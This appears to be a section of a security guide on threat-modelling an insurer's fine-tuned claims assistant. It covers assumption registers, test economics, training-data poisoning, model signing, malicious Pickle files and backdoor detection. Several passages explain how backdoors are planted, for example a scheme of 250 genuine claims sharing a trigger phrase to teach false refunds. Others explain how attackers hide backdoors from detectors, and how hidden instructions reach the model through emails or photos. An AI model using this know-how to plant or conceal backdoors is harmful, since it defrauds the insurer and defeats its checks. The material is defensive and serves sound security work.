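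Having people read the diagram from different points of view also helps. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that reviewers who each took a particular perspective caught 35% more defects than reviewers without one, with a range of 15% to 50% across studies. Those reviewers were looking for ordinary defects in software documents, so the figure may not apply to security assumptions. Still, a claims handler will probably know that two customers sometimes share a claim file, which a model developer is unlikely to think of.

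Analysts make assumptions while drawing the diagram and during the later analysis, so someone should write them down as people say them. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study of two teams, both teams read their recorded assumptions aloud when deciding which threats to discard, to make sure they didn't overlook anything. It also makes sense to record which threats the team discarded because of each assumption, so the team knows which ones to reconsider if the assumption turns out to be false.

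### Making an entry testable

The last step is to rewrite each assumption so that a test could prove it false. Untestable requirements are an old problem in software. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, quotes a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier, who warned that it is easy to write specifications "in such terms that conformance is impossible to demonstrate". Hosier's example was a requirement that a program "satisfactorily process all input traffic". Eighteen years later, Boehm's students were still finding requirements for an "appropriate response" in the projects they studied.

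The entry "The data is trusted" is similarly vague. It doesn't specify which data, or what the insurer trusts it not to contain. No observation could prove it false, because it only describes how the team feels about the data. "No outsider can place text in the fine-tuning data" is much better, because a single customer email in the archive would disprove it, and anybody with access can look for one. Words such as "secure", "small" and "appropriate" are usually a sign that an entry needs rewriting.

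A good way to check an entry is to write down, before testing, the result that would prove it false. If nobody can think of one, the entry is too vague. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) proposes a similar method. A team turns its assumptions into testable statements, then challenges them with simulated attacks and other evidence before choosing safeguards. The method also calls for at least one credible alternative explanation where appropriate. For instance, if 50 emails with hidden instructions produce no false refunds, the filter may have worked, or the test copy of the payment system may have been switched off.

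Some entries are hard to assess even when they are clearly worded. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that it can be hard to tell how far a stated assumption holds for the deployed system, and how much its failure would weaken the overall guarantee. For example, testers could disprove "The model has no backdoor" by finding a trigger, but failing to find one would not prove it true. The insurer should still keep the entry, because the design's security depends on it.

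### The register for the insurer's assistant

An assumption register lists each assumption with its owner, test, date and result. The example below covers the insurer's six main assumptions. It uses job titles and project stages, but a real register should contain names and calendar dates.

| Entry | Assumption | What would prove it false | Owner | Test due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | No outsider can place text in the fine-tuning data | An email in the archive written by a customer | Data manager | Start of design | False |
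| A2 | The downloaded model is the publisher's and has no backdoor | A file that does not match the publisher's signature or hash, or a trigger that changes the model's behaviour | Lead model developer | Before fine-tuning | Not yet tested |
| A3 | The input filter stops instructions hidden in emails | A hidden instruction that passes the filter and changes what the assistant does | Security lead | Before choosing the base model, and again after fine-tuning | Not yet tested |
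| A4 | The model sees only the sender's claim file | Text from another customer's file in the model's input | Claims database manager | Before integration | Not yet tested |
| A5 | A manipulated model can cause only small losses, meaning no more than £10,000 a day | Payments above that total when a program in the model's place requests as many refunds as it can | Payments manager | Before integration | Not yet tested |
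| A6 | The test environment cannot reach live payments or the internet | A successful connection to either | Infrastructure manager | Before any other test that runs the model | Not yet tested |

A1 is false. Customers wrote many of the 2 million emails, so outsiders have already placed text in the data. To discover this, the insurer only needed to write the assumption down and compare it with the archive. It can't make A1 true without giving up the customers' emails, so it needs to replace A1 with a weaker assumption, such as that its checks would catch a group of malicious emails large enough to change the model's behaviour. The new assumption needs its own entry and test.

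A2 assumes both that the model is the file the publisher released and that it has no backdoor. Checking a signature tests only the first assumption, because the publisher or one of its suppliers could have put a backdoor in the file. Some teams would prefer to list the two assumptions separately, so that a good result on the first doesn't hide the lack of one on the second.

In A5, "small" had no definite meaning until the payments manager set it at £10,000 a day, which allows 50 refunds of £200. This figure is also a design decision. If the payment system enforces the limit whatever the model requests, the insurer can limit its refund losses without assuming anything about the model's honesty. The insurer still has to check that the limit works, including when several refunds arrive at once.

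A register is also useful to attackers because it describes how to defeat the system. That is a reason for the insurer to restrict who can read it, but secrecy also prevents outside review. SecureDrop, a system for receiving documents from anonymous sources, publishes its key security assumptions so that outsiders can examine them. The insurer could get some of the same benefit by showing its register to an independent reviewer.

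### Ranking the entries

A team can rank its listed assumptions by how much harm would follow if each were false, how much the team doubts it, and how much extra work a late discovery would cause. Ranking matters because some faults do far more damage than others. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime, and they conclude that it is worth concentrating testing on high-risk situations. The analysis concerns downtime rather than security losses, but a team that can properly test only three of its six assumptions faces the same kind of choice.

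A short written reason for each assumption's place in the testing order is usually more helpful than a numerical score, because a colleague can disagree with the reason. Scoring each factor from one to five and multiplying the scores can give the same result for an unlikely disaster and a likely nuisance, and the scores are only guesses.

The insurer should test A6 first. If it is false, a test of any other entry could pay out real money or attack another company's computers. A network engineer can probably check the connections in a day. The insurer should test A5 next because it affects the ranking of the others. If the daily limit holds, a successful hidden instruction can cost the insurer at most £10,000 in refunds before someone can notice the next day. The limit doesn't protect privacy, so the insurer should also test A4 early. All three entries can be tested before the model is finished.

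A2 is harder to rank. The insurer may think a backdoor unlikely if it downloaded the model from a well-known publisher, but everything it does afterwards builds on that model. It should at least check the file before paying for fine-tuning. A3 is the most doubtful assumption and will get the most attention, since the NCSC expects that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection. The team should expect to find A3 false as written and use the test to learn how often the filter fails. An early test on the base model would help, but the filter is fairly easy to replace, so discovering a problem with A3 a little late would waste less work than discovering one with A2 late.

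### When an early test is worth its cost

For a closer decision, the team can compare the cost of a test with the money it would save on average. An early test is worth running if:

p × d × (late cost − early cost) > cost of the test

Here p is the chance that the assumption is false, and d is the chance that the test detects a false assumption. The early cost is what the insurer would pay to correct the fault now. The late cost is what it would pay if it found the fault later, including any losses in the meantime.

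A4 is the assumption that the model sees only the sender's claim file. Suppose the team puts the chance that this is false at 0.2, because the claims database is old and several departments have written their own ways of searching it. A thorough test would cost £5,000 and have a 0.8 chance of exposing a fault. Changing the design now would cost £20,000. Changing it after release would cost £150,000, including rebuilding the database connection, repeating the insurer's tests and dealing with the customers whose files had leaked.

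The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.8 × £130,000, or £20,800. After paying £5,000 for the test, the insurer is £15,800 better off on average. Comparing total expected costs gives the same result. Without the test, the insurer expects to pay 0.2 × £150,000, or £30,000. With it, the insurer pays £5,000 for the test, has a 0.16 chance of paying £20,000 for an early correction, and has a 0.04 chance of missing the fault and paying £150,000 later, for an expected total of £14,200.

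A weak test lowers the expected saving. Suppose the testers only ask the assistant to show them another customer's file and record a pass when it refuses. The model may refuse even when the file is in its input, so d, the chance of exposing the fault, might be only 0.2. The expected saving then falls to £5,200, and a £5,000 test leaves the insurer just £200 better off. If d is 0.1, the insurer loses £2,400 on average. The test breaks even when d is about 0.19.

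A weak test can also give false confidence. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance that A4 is false drops from 20% to just under 5%, but if the weak test finds nothing, it drops only to about 17%. Either result would appear in the register as "passed", so the register should describe the test as well as the result.

The rule leaves out false alarms, where a test reports a fault that isn't there. If the thorough test did this 5% of the time when A4 was true, and each false alarm led to £20,000 of unnecessary work, its average benefit would fall by £800. The rule also treats the late cost as a single figure, although a false assumption may do no harm for years if nobody exploits it. And it uses averages, which are a poor guide when the company could not survive the loss or the law requires the check.

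Nobody at the insurer will know the exact value of p, but they may not need to. The thorough early test of A4 is worth its cost if p is above about 0.05, so the decision is the same whether p is 0.1 or 0.3. A disagreement about the late cost could matter more, and the evidence on that cost is poor.

### Whether late correction really costs more

Software developers have long believed that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it remains. The usual source is Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and expanded on it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His chart used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Twenty years later, Boehm and Basili wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" more expensive than doing so during requirements and design. McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) repeats a range of 50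 to 200 times for faults in requirements, taken from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

Boehm and Basili qualified their 100-to-1 ratio in two ways that people who quote it tend to leave out. They added "often" to the claim after an earlier version of their list, because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. They also said that good architecture could greatly reduce the ratio, even in large critical systems, by confining most corrections to small, separate modules.

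The original evidence is also hard to check. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016) searched the literature and traced nearly every citation to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. They identified nine sources of evidence from real projects, but could no longer access the data behind many of the conclusions. In one later table of supposed studies, only Boehm's book used real project data, and several other entries were fictitious examples. Another popular set of ratios puts the cost after release at 60 to 100 times the cost during design. *Rubric*, a set of online notes on the origins of claims about software, traces these ratios to 1981 course notes from an IBM "Systems Sciences Institute" and reports little evidence that the institute existed.

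Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute in which developers log their working time in minutes. For each fault, the developers also recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of faults it dealt with. They then compared faults introduced in the same phase but removed at different times.

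The table gives their median times in minutes. The third column shows the slowest of the later phases, which was not always the last.

| Where the fault arose | Earliest check recorded | Slowest later phase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 (design inspection) | 15 (integration test) | 1.5 |
| Planning | 8 (requirements review) | 24 (unit test) | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 (requirements review) | 33 (integration test) | 2.5 |
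| Design | 11 (design review) | 17 (integration test) | 1.5 |
| Coding | 10 (code review) | 16 (acceptance test) | 1.6 |

Only the increase for planning faults was both unlikely to be chance and large enough to matter under the researchers' statistical tests. Difficult faults did not take vastly longer to fix late either. Among requirements faults, the 90th percentile rose from 42 minutes at the first review to 126 minutes in system testing, another threefold increase. Menzies and colleagues concluded that fixing faults late was not consistently or substantially harder in these projects.

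This is good evidence against a universal factor of 100, but the times varied so much within each phase that the statistical tests could have missed a real, moderate increase. The slowest later median is also higher in every row. About a quarter of the faults were simple documentation errors, and the researchers did not separate serious faults from minor ones. The projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days, so Boehm and Basili would have expected a low ratio anyway.

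Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, while the figure of 100 is about faults found afterwards. Menzies and colleagues reply, fairly, that the older studies also reported steep increases well before delivery, but this does not show what happens once the insurer's customers' files have leaked. They also disclose that two of them worked for the organisation that developed the Team Software Process. The method aims to remove faults early, and the teams studied removed 44% of them before coding began, so the teams may have avoided the conditions that make late correction expensive.

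Other data suggest that the cost of fixing a fault rises moderately with delay in some projects. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (Shape of Code, 2021), Derek Jones plots about 7,000 faults from one project that developed safety-critical software. The time to fix a fault rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between its introduction and its discovery, so a fault found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. Jones also points out that finding faults early takes effort. For example, people may refuse to read a requirements document but be happy to try a working program.

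Menzies and colleagues also mention reports on both sides. NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center found that certain noncritical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 between faults found after delivery and faults found early in large projects, but did not provide the raw data. The ratio depends on the project and the fault, so a single figure can't cover both a spelling mistake and a badly designed payment system.

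The insurer's £5,000 test would break even at a ratio of about 2.6, far below 100. In the A4 example, the late cost was 7.5 times the early cost. At 3, the highest ratio in the table, the insurer would still gain £1,400 on average. At 1.5 it would lose £3,400 and should put the test off unless it had another reason to run it. The insurer therefore needs to estimate what this particular correction would cost at each stage. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about a system's basic architecture may be too expensive to change later, and the way the assistant gets its claim files is probably one of those decisions.

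### When correction means retraining

Correcting A4, A5 or A6 is ordinary software work. If A1 or A2 is false, however, the insurer may have to retrain the assistant and test it again, even if the original mistake was small.

Suppose it costs £20,000 to find and remove the bad emails, whenever the insurer does it. A fine-tuning run costs £15,000, and the tests that follow cost £25,000. If the insurer discovers the problem after testing the assistant, it pays £60,000, of which £40,000 is for repeating the fine-tuning and tests. This amount doesn't depend on how many bad habits the assistant learned from the emails. If the problem is in the base model, the total may be higher, since the insurer would have to choose a replacement and adapt the rest of the system to it.

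These figures would be quite different for another developer. For a company that trains a large model from scratch, computing time may be most of the bill. An insurer that fine-tunes only a small adaptation layer might finish the run overnight for a few hundred pounds and spend far more on testing. If the assistant favours certain claims, the insurer could also send those claims to a member of staff instead of retraining immediately. This costs money but makes a new model less urgent.

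Checking the emails early avoids repeated work, but how much this saves over checking them late is much less certain. Menzies and colleagues studied conventional software projects, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices, and the times they report in minutes are no guide to the cost of retraining a model. Booth and colleagues say only that organisations may need to update their cost models to account for AI development.

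The insurer can collect better evidence itself by recording the staff time, computing charges and testing costs of its first fine-tuning run to learn roughly what a second would cost. Before the first run, it can ask its developers for low and high estimates of that cost and see whether both lead to the same decision about testing. They almost certainly will for a check as cheap as comparing a downloaded file with the publisher's signature.

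### How the list goes wrong

Security assumptions are specific to a design, so it is better to draw the diagram first and use a catalogue of attacks afterwards to look for gaps. Some teams copy their list from a catalogue instead. They might write down data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection but never ask how the claims database selects which file to send. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, Sotiropoulos lists common threats to AI systems and warns that new ones will emerge. If an entry would make equal sense in a hospital's register, the insurer's team should ask what it means for claims and refunds.

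A related mistake is to mark part of the diagram as trusted without recording the decision to exclude it as an assumption in the register. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, one of the teams discussed which parts of the system it could leave out of the analysis because it assumed they were trustworthy. Every team has to leave something out because it can't analyse everything. The insurer might reasonably exclude its payment system, which has worked for years, but the people who built it expected the requests to come from staff.

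An assumption may also have no owner. The model developers may believe that the purchasing department checked the publisher, and the purchasing department may believe that checking a model is a technical matter. A contract can give some of the work to a supplier, but the publisher of a free open-weight model has probably promised the insurer nothing. The owner should therefore be one named person at the insurer, with enough authority to get the test done and to delay the project if it fails. It is often better for somebody else to run the test, because the owner may want it to pass.

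Other teams write a good threat model at the start and never open it again, even though designs change a great deal during development. Boehm reported in 1979 that the requirements of an average project at one IBM software organisation changed by 25% before it was finished. That figure is old, but a modern team that can try a new prompt or connect a new tool in an afternoon has even more opportunity to change its design without noticing the effect on security.

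A fixed review schedule helps, and Sotiropoulos suggests basing it on risk, from continuous, daily or weekly reviews in high-risk cases to quarterly or annual ones in lower-risk cases. But the team should also return to the diagram whenever someone proposes a new data flow or permission. For example, if the insurer let customers attach photographs of damaged goods, a claimant could put an instruction in a photograph. The input filter reads only the email's text, so A3 would be false even if the filter had passed every earlier test.

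## Testing assumptions about training data and acquired models

The insurer should test A1 and A2, the register's entries on the training data and the downloaded model, before paying for any fine-tuning. A1 is false as first written, so the insurer now relies on the weaker version, that its checks would catch a group of malicious emails large enough to change the model's behaviour. To test this, the insurer needs to know roughly how large such a group would be.

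### How many malicious examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that training datasets had grown from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions of samples from the internet. They described two ways for an attacker to get malicious examples into them. The first works on datasets that are lists of web addresses instead of fixed copies of the content. An attacker who gains control of some of those addresses can change the content after the publisher has checked it. In the second, called frontrunning, the attacker edits a page just before someone takes a snapshot of the site, so that moderators have no time to undo the edit.

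The researchers studied both attacks on 10 popular datasets. Their proposed defences included checking that content had not changed and taking snapshots in a random order. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

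The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. For the two smaller sizes, the team also trained versions with half and twice as much clean data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

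The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it failed. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

A smaller experiment was closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

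The study has several limits. Souly and colleagues do not know whether a more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish, such as taking a malicious action in a particular context, would need more poisoned examples. Their largest model was small by current standards. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, and in one of their tests the pretraining backdoors did not survive later safety training, though they cite earlier work in which backdoors did, particularly in larger models. They also assumed that the attacker could write the poisoned examples freely. Nobody seems to have repeated the pretraining experiments at the same scale yet.

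For the insurer, 250 emails would be 0.0125% of its 2 million, while a fixed share of 0.1% would be 2,000 emails. The calculations below use 250 as an illustration, because nobody has tested how many emails it takes to teach a claims assistant to approve false refunds. The real number could be 50 or 5,000.

### What provenance and filtering can show

The easiest check is to find out where each email came from, which the NIST profile recommends under PW.3. The insurer can record the sender, the date, the policy the email concerns and the employee who labelled it. The insurer can't tell from these records why a customer wrote something. They are most useful after the insurer finds one malicious email, because it can then look at everything else from the same sender.

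If a company cannot vet its labellers, the NCSC suggests dividing a dataset so that no labeller can access all of it, which limits the damage one dishonest person can do. It also recommends keeping earlier versions of a dataset so that a team can return to one it knows is good.

After checking the archive, the insurer should also compute a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. If the hash is still the same when fine-tuning begins, nobody has altered the emails since the check. The hash won't reveal a malicious email that was already in the archive when it was computed.

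Anomaly detection looks for emails that differ from the rest, for example because they contain very unlikely words. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the poisoned emails and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 225 poisoned emails and about 20,000 harmless ones, so somebody would have to read roughly 90 flagged emails to find each poisoned one. That is tedious, but much better than reading 8,000 emails chosen at random to find each one.

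However, the 90% figure depends on the attacker writing strange emails. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have used. A detector that looks for odd words would probably flag an email containing a polite, grammatical trigger sentence no more often than any other email. Looking for sentences that recur across many customers' emails could help detect a fixed phrase, but not a writing style.

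### The chance of finding a poisoned email by reading

The insurer could also ask its staff to read a random sample. If k of the N emails in the archive are poisoned and the staff read n, the chance that the sample contains at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 250 poisoned emails among 2 million, a sample of 5,000 has about a 47% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the staff would have to read about 24,000 emails, which would take 200 hours at 30 seconds each. If the attacker had needed 2,000 poisoned emails, as the older assumption implied, the same sample would have had a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. A sample of 5,000 once looked generous, but it is rather weak given the finding by Souly and colleagues.

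The reader must also recognise the email as malicious. If readers recognise only some of the poisoned emails they see, n/N in the formula must be multiplied by the share they recognise.

| Share of poisoned emails that readers recognise | Chance that 5,000 emails expose the attack | Emails to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 24,000 |
| Half | 27% | 48,000 |
| One in ten | 6% | 238,000 |

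The case in the bottom row may be the most realistic. An attacker could submit 250 small, genuine claims by email, all containing the same unusual but harmless phrase, such as a greeting. Staff would correctly approve them, and the model might learn to approve claims that contain the phrase. Someone who read only one of these emails would have no reason to object to it.

The insurer can measure how well its readers detect attacks by planting, say, 40 invented emails of different kinds in a sample without telling them. If the readers find 20, the middle row applies, at least for attacks like those the testers thought of. Someone must keep a list of the planted emails and remove them all before fine-tuning.

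### Design changes that beat more sampling

If the number of poisoned emails matters more than their share, the insurer can protect itself by training on fewer emails. Suppose it picks 20,000 of the 2 million at random and fine-tunes on those alone. On average, the selection would contain 2.5 of the 250 poisoned emails, and it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing ten or more. To get 250 into the selection, the attacker would need about 25,000 in the archive, which would be much harder to hide.

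The staff could also read all 20,000 emails in the smaller training set in about 167 hours, less time than they would need for the sample of 24,000. Reading that sample would still leave 1,976,000 emails in the larger training set unread.

The selection must be random, or at least unpredictable. If the insurer chose the best-written emails, an attacker could get their own emails selected by writing them well. Training on fewer emails may also make the assistant less accurate. The insurer can test this by fine-tuning on 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 emails and comparing the results, and it may well find that it doesn't need all 2 million.

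Two other rules would take almost no effort to apply. The insurer could accept no more than five emails from any one policyholder, so an attacker would need 50 policies to supply 250. It could also exclude every email that arrived after outsiders could have known about the project. The timing defences in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* use the same reasoning, that an attacker who doesn't know training is coming has little reason to prepare for it.

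In the fine-tuning attack by Souly and colleagues, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. The insurer can stop customers from dictating bad answers by training its assistant only to reproduce decisions made by staff, so that customers write only the emails. The attack with 250 genuine claims would still be possible.

Researchers are also working on defences that act during training. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a method in which the developer adds defensive examples equal to 1% of the training data. In its experiments, this reduced the success of several backdoor attacks to nearly zero, but smaller amounts did not reliably stop the stronger attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), however, argues that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. The insurer would do better to begin with the smaller selection, the limit per customer and the cut-off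 date, because none of them requires it to guess what the trigger looks like.

### Whether developers can avoid untrusted data

The NCSC advises developers to use untrusted data only as a last resort, because researchers have tested techniques for finding poisoned examples, or limiting their effect, mainly in academic settings. It also says that tools that scan data for tampering are imperfect. Where trusted data is scarce, it suggests alternatives such as synthetic data but warns that these have their own problems.

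The practical objection is that nobody can train a large language model this way. Carlini and colleagues call it infeasible to check billions of examples by hand, and pretraining data usually comes from the public web. Even the web's better-maintained parts are open to attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 work that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a large and common training dataset, which is far more than 250 documents.

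The objection is right about pretraining. The advice is still good for fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples may be enough and a company can choose them. The insurer can decide how many customer emails to use and how much influence each customer has, even though it can't make the customers trustworthy. It had no say in the web pages used to train its base model, which somebody else selected before the project began. If any of those pages were poisoned, the insurer would have acquired the effects with the model's weights.

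### What a valid signature proves

The first check on a downloaded model is whether the file is the one the publisher released. The insurer can check this by comparing the file's hash with the publisher's, but only if it gets the publisher's hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the hash appears on the same page as the file, an attacker who has taken over the page can replace both.

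A digital signature is stronger than a hash alone. *Sentry* (2025) explains how signing works in Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The recipient recomputes the hash and uses the publisher's public key or certificate to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since somebody with the publisher's key signed it.

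The insurer must also check whose signature it is. Anyone can sign a model, so an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious one. IBM, which offers signatures for its open-weight models as an experimental feature, tells users to confirm that the signature comes from a particular IBM address. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves recipients to decide which claims to trust. The insurer therefore needs a written rule, such as accepting only files signed by the publisher it has chosen.

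These checks would catch a model like PoisonGPT, the disguised model that researchers uploaded to a public hub. According to Google (2023), a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the person who signed it, though signing "cannot answer every question" about a model.

In particular, a signature can't show that a model is harmless. Suppose a well-known publisher unknowingly trains on web data containing 250 malicious documents that plant a backdoor, then signs the finished model in good faith. The insurer's check would correctly confirm that the backdoored file came from the publisher.

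A signature also may not cover every file the insurer uses. A language model usually comes with configuration files and a template that arranges the user's text before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through such files when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole package and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but few publishers on open model hubs do this.

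*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses a similar problem caused by quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. The smaller file has different contents, so the signature on the original does not cover it. If the insurer wants a quantized model, it should either get one that the publisher has signed or quantize the verified original itself.

Many publishers do not sign their models, though signing is becoming more common. OpenSSF, an open source security foundation, has published a standard format for model signatures, and NVIDIA reports that it has used the format for all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. If a model is unsigned, the most the insurer can do is download it from the publisher's own account, record the file's hash and make sure it uses the same file from then on.

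### Scanning a model file for code

Loading a Pickle file can run code because the file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and some of those instructions import and run functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, that stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

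The simplest remedy is to avoid Pickle. SafeTensors, an alternative from Hugging Face, stores only the weights, so loading a file gives an attacker far fewer opportunities. But in March 2025 about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained Pickle files, often beside a SafeTensors copy of the same model. The insurer should download only the SafeTensors copy and set its software to reject any other format.

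If a model exists only as a Pickle file, a restricted loader can limit which functions the file may call. PyTorch has one, but Kellas and colleagues found that it would reject at least one model in 15.4% of the Pickle-only repositories they examined, and some libraries disable it for that reason. Their tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions a genuine model needs and blocks the others. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

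Scanners try to identify malicious files before anyone loads them. Some look mainly for functions on a list of dangerous ones, some accept only functions on a list of safe ones, and some do both (*DITTO*, 2026). *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) compared three free scanners on artificial Pickle and PyTorch files. The test included 70 groups of malicious files and 65 groups of harmless ones, grouped so that renamed copies of a file counted once.

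| Scanner | Malicious groups detected (of 70) | Harmless groups flagged (of 65) | Groups with no verdict (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |

ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached no verdict on half the groups, including 48 of the malicious ones. ModelAudit flagged every malicious group, but also nearly all the harmless ones. Those warnings had some basis, because the harmless files used features that can run code, but a team that gets a warning about almost every file will soon stop reading them. Combining the scanners did not help, because ModelAudit had already caught all the malicious groups and the other two scanners could not cancel its false alarms.

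Other tests give different figures. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) introduces ModelShield, which monitors what a file does when it runs. On the 336 models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. PickleScan, which examines files without running them, missed only five but wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. A scanner's performance depends heavily on the files in the test, so the insurer shouldn't choose a scanner based on a single percentage.

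The wording of a scanner's report can also mislead. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) evaluated the scanners built into Hugging Face and found that one reported "No issue" for a format it did not support. The insurer should record "not scanned" as a separate result from "passed".

Booth and colleagues give High priority to scanning models for malware and backdoors (PW.7.2), but only Low priority to considering safer file formats (PW.6.1). For the insurer, these priorities should be reversed, because choosing SafeTensors takes a few minutes and removes most of the danger that these scanners check for.

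### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

None of those scanners would detect a poisoned model in a safe format, because the file contains only numbers and the backdoor is in their values. A tester has to study the model's behaviour or its weights to find the backdoor.

Ordinary performance tests are of little use for detecting backdoors. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored model and a clean one through eight standard benchmarks, and their scores differed by at most one percentage point on each. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. If it consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years.

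A cleverer method is to use the model's own outputs to find the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, put backdoors into six open-weight models. They gave each model an ordinary request, such as one for a coffee recipe, and used its reply as the next input, up to ten times in a row. Some of these chains reached a trigger. The method found backdoors in five of the six models, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Simply repeating the same request succeeded in only one of 120 attempts.

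Each starting request had only a 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, so testers need to try many. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would miss a backdoor less than 2% of the time. But the method missed the backdoor in one of the six models despite 20 attempts, which suggests that some backdoors are much harder to reach than others. Testers must also recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it gives an unjustified £200 refund that looks like any other.

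Testers with access to a model's weights can also check for a backdoor by adding a new one and watching how quickly the model learns it. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a model with a backdoor learns a second one more easily than a clean model does. Its method for removing backdoors cut their success rate from at least 95% to under 1% in the paper's own experiments.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that identifies part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. On two small models, the method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method found none of the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to avoid it. In the eight models where the attacker had hidden the evidence under random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

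That last result is the most important for A2. Most detection methods work well against backdoors whose makers didn't try to hide them, but anyone who publishes a poisoned model in 2026 can read the same papers as the insurer. One or two of these tests are still worth running because some attackers are careless, but a good result should make the insurer only slightly more confident.

### Testing A2 before paying for fine-tuning

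When it downloads the model, the insurer can do most of what PW.4.4 calls for. It should download the SafeTensors files from the publisher's own account, verify the signature on the complete package if there is one, and record the hash of every file, including the templates and settings. It should then load the model on an isolated machine and compare its scores on a few public benchmarks with those the publisher reported. A large difference would suggest that the insurer has the wrong model or a damaged file. These checks should take a day or two in total.

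The insurer could learn more from a small trial in which it fine-tunes the model on 2,000 emails it has read, then repeats the process with a harmless backdoor of its own. For example, some emails could contain an invented street name, with a correct answer that begins with "Certainly". The insurer could plant 25, 50, 100 and 250 such emails in separate trials to see how many its own model needs to learn the backdoor. It could then use that number in the sampling calculation instead of the borrowed 250. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, so a result from 2,000 emails should be a reasonable guide to a larger run.

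The same trial tests the insurer's detection methods. If a tester who doesn't know the street name can't find the planted backdoor, the insurer has no reason to think the tester would find a real one. The insurer should delete the trial models afterwards, since each has a backdoor that several employees know about.

The trial can't establish whether the publisher's model already had a backdoor, because the team won't have seen the pretraining data and can't test a trigger it doesn't know. The insurer's fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor, as further clean training did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it might not.

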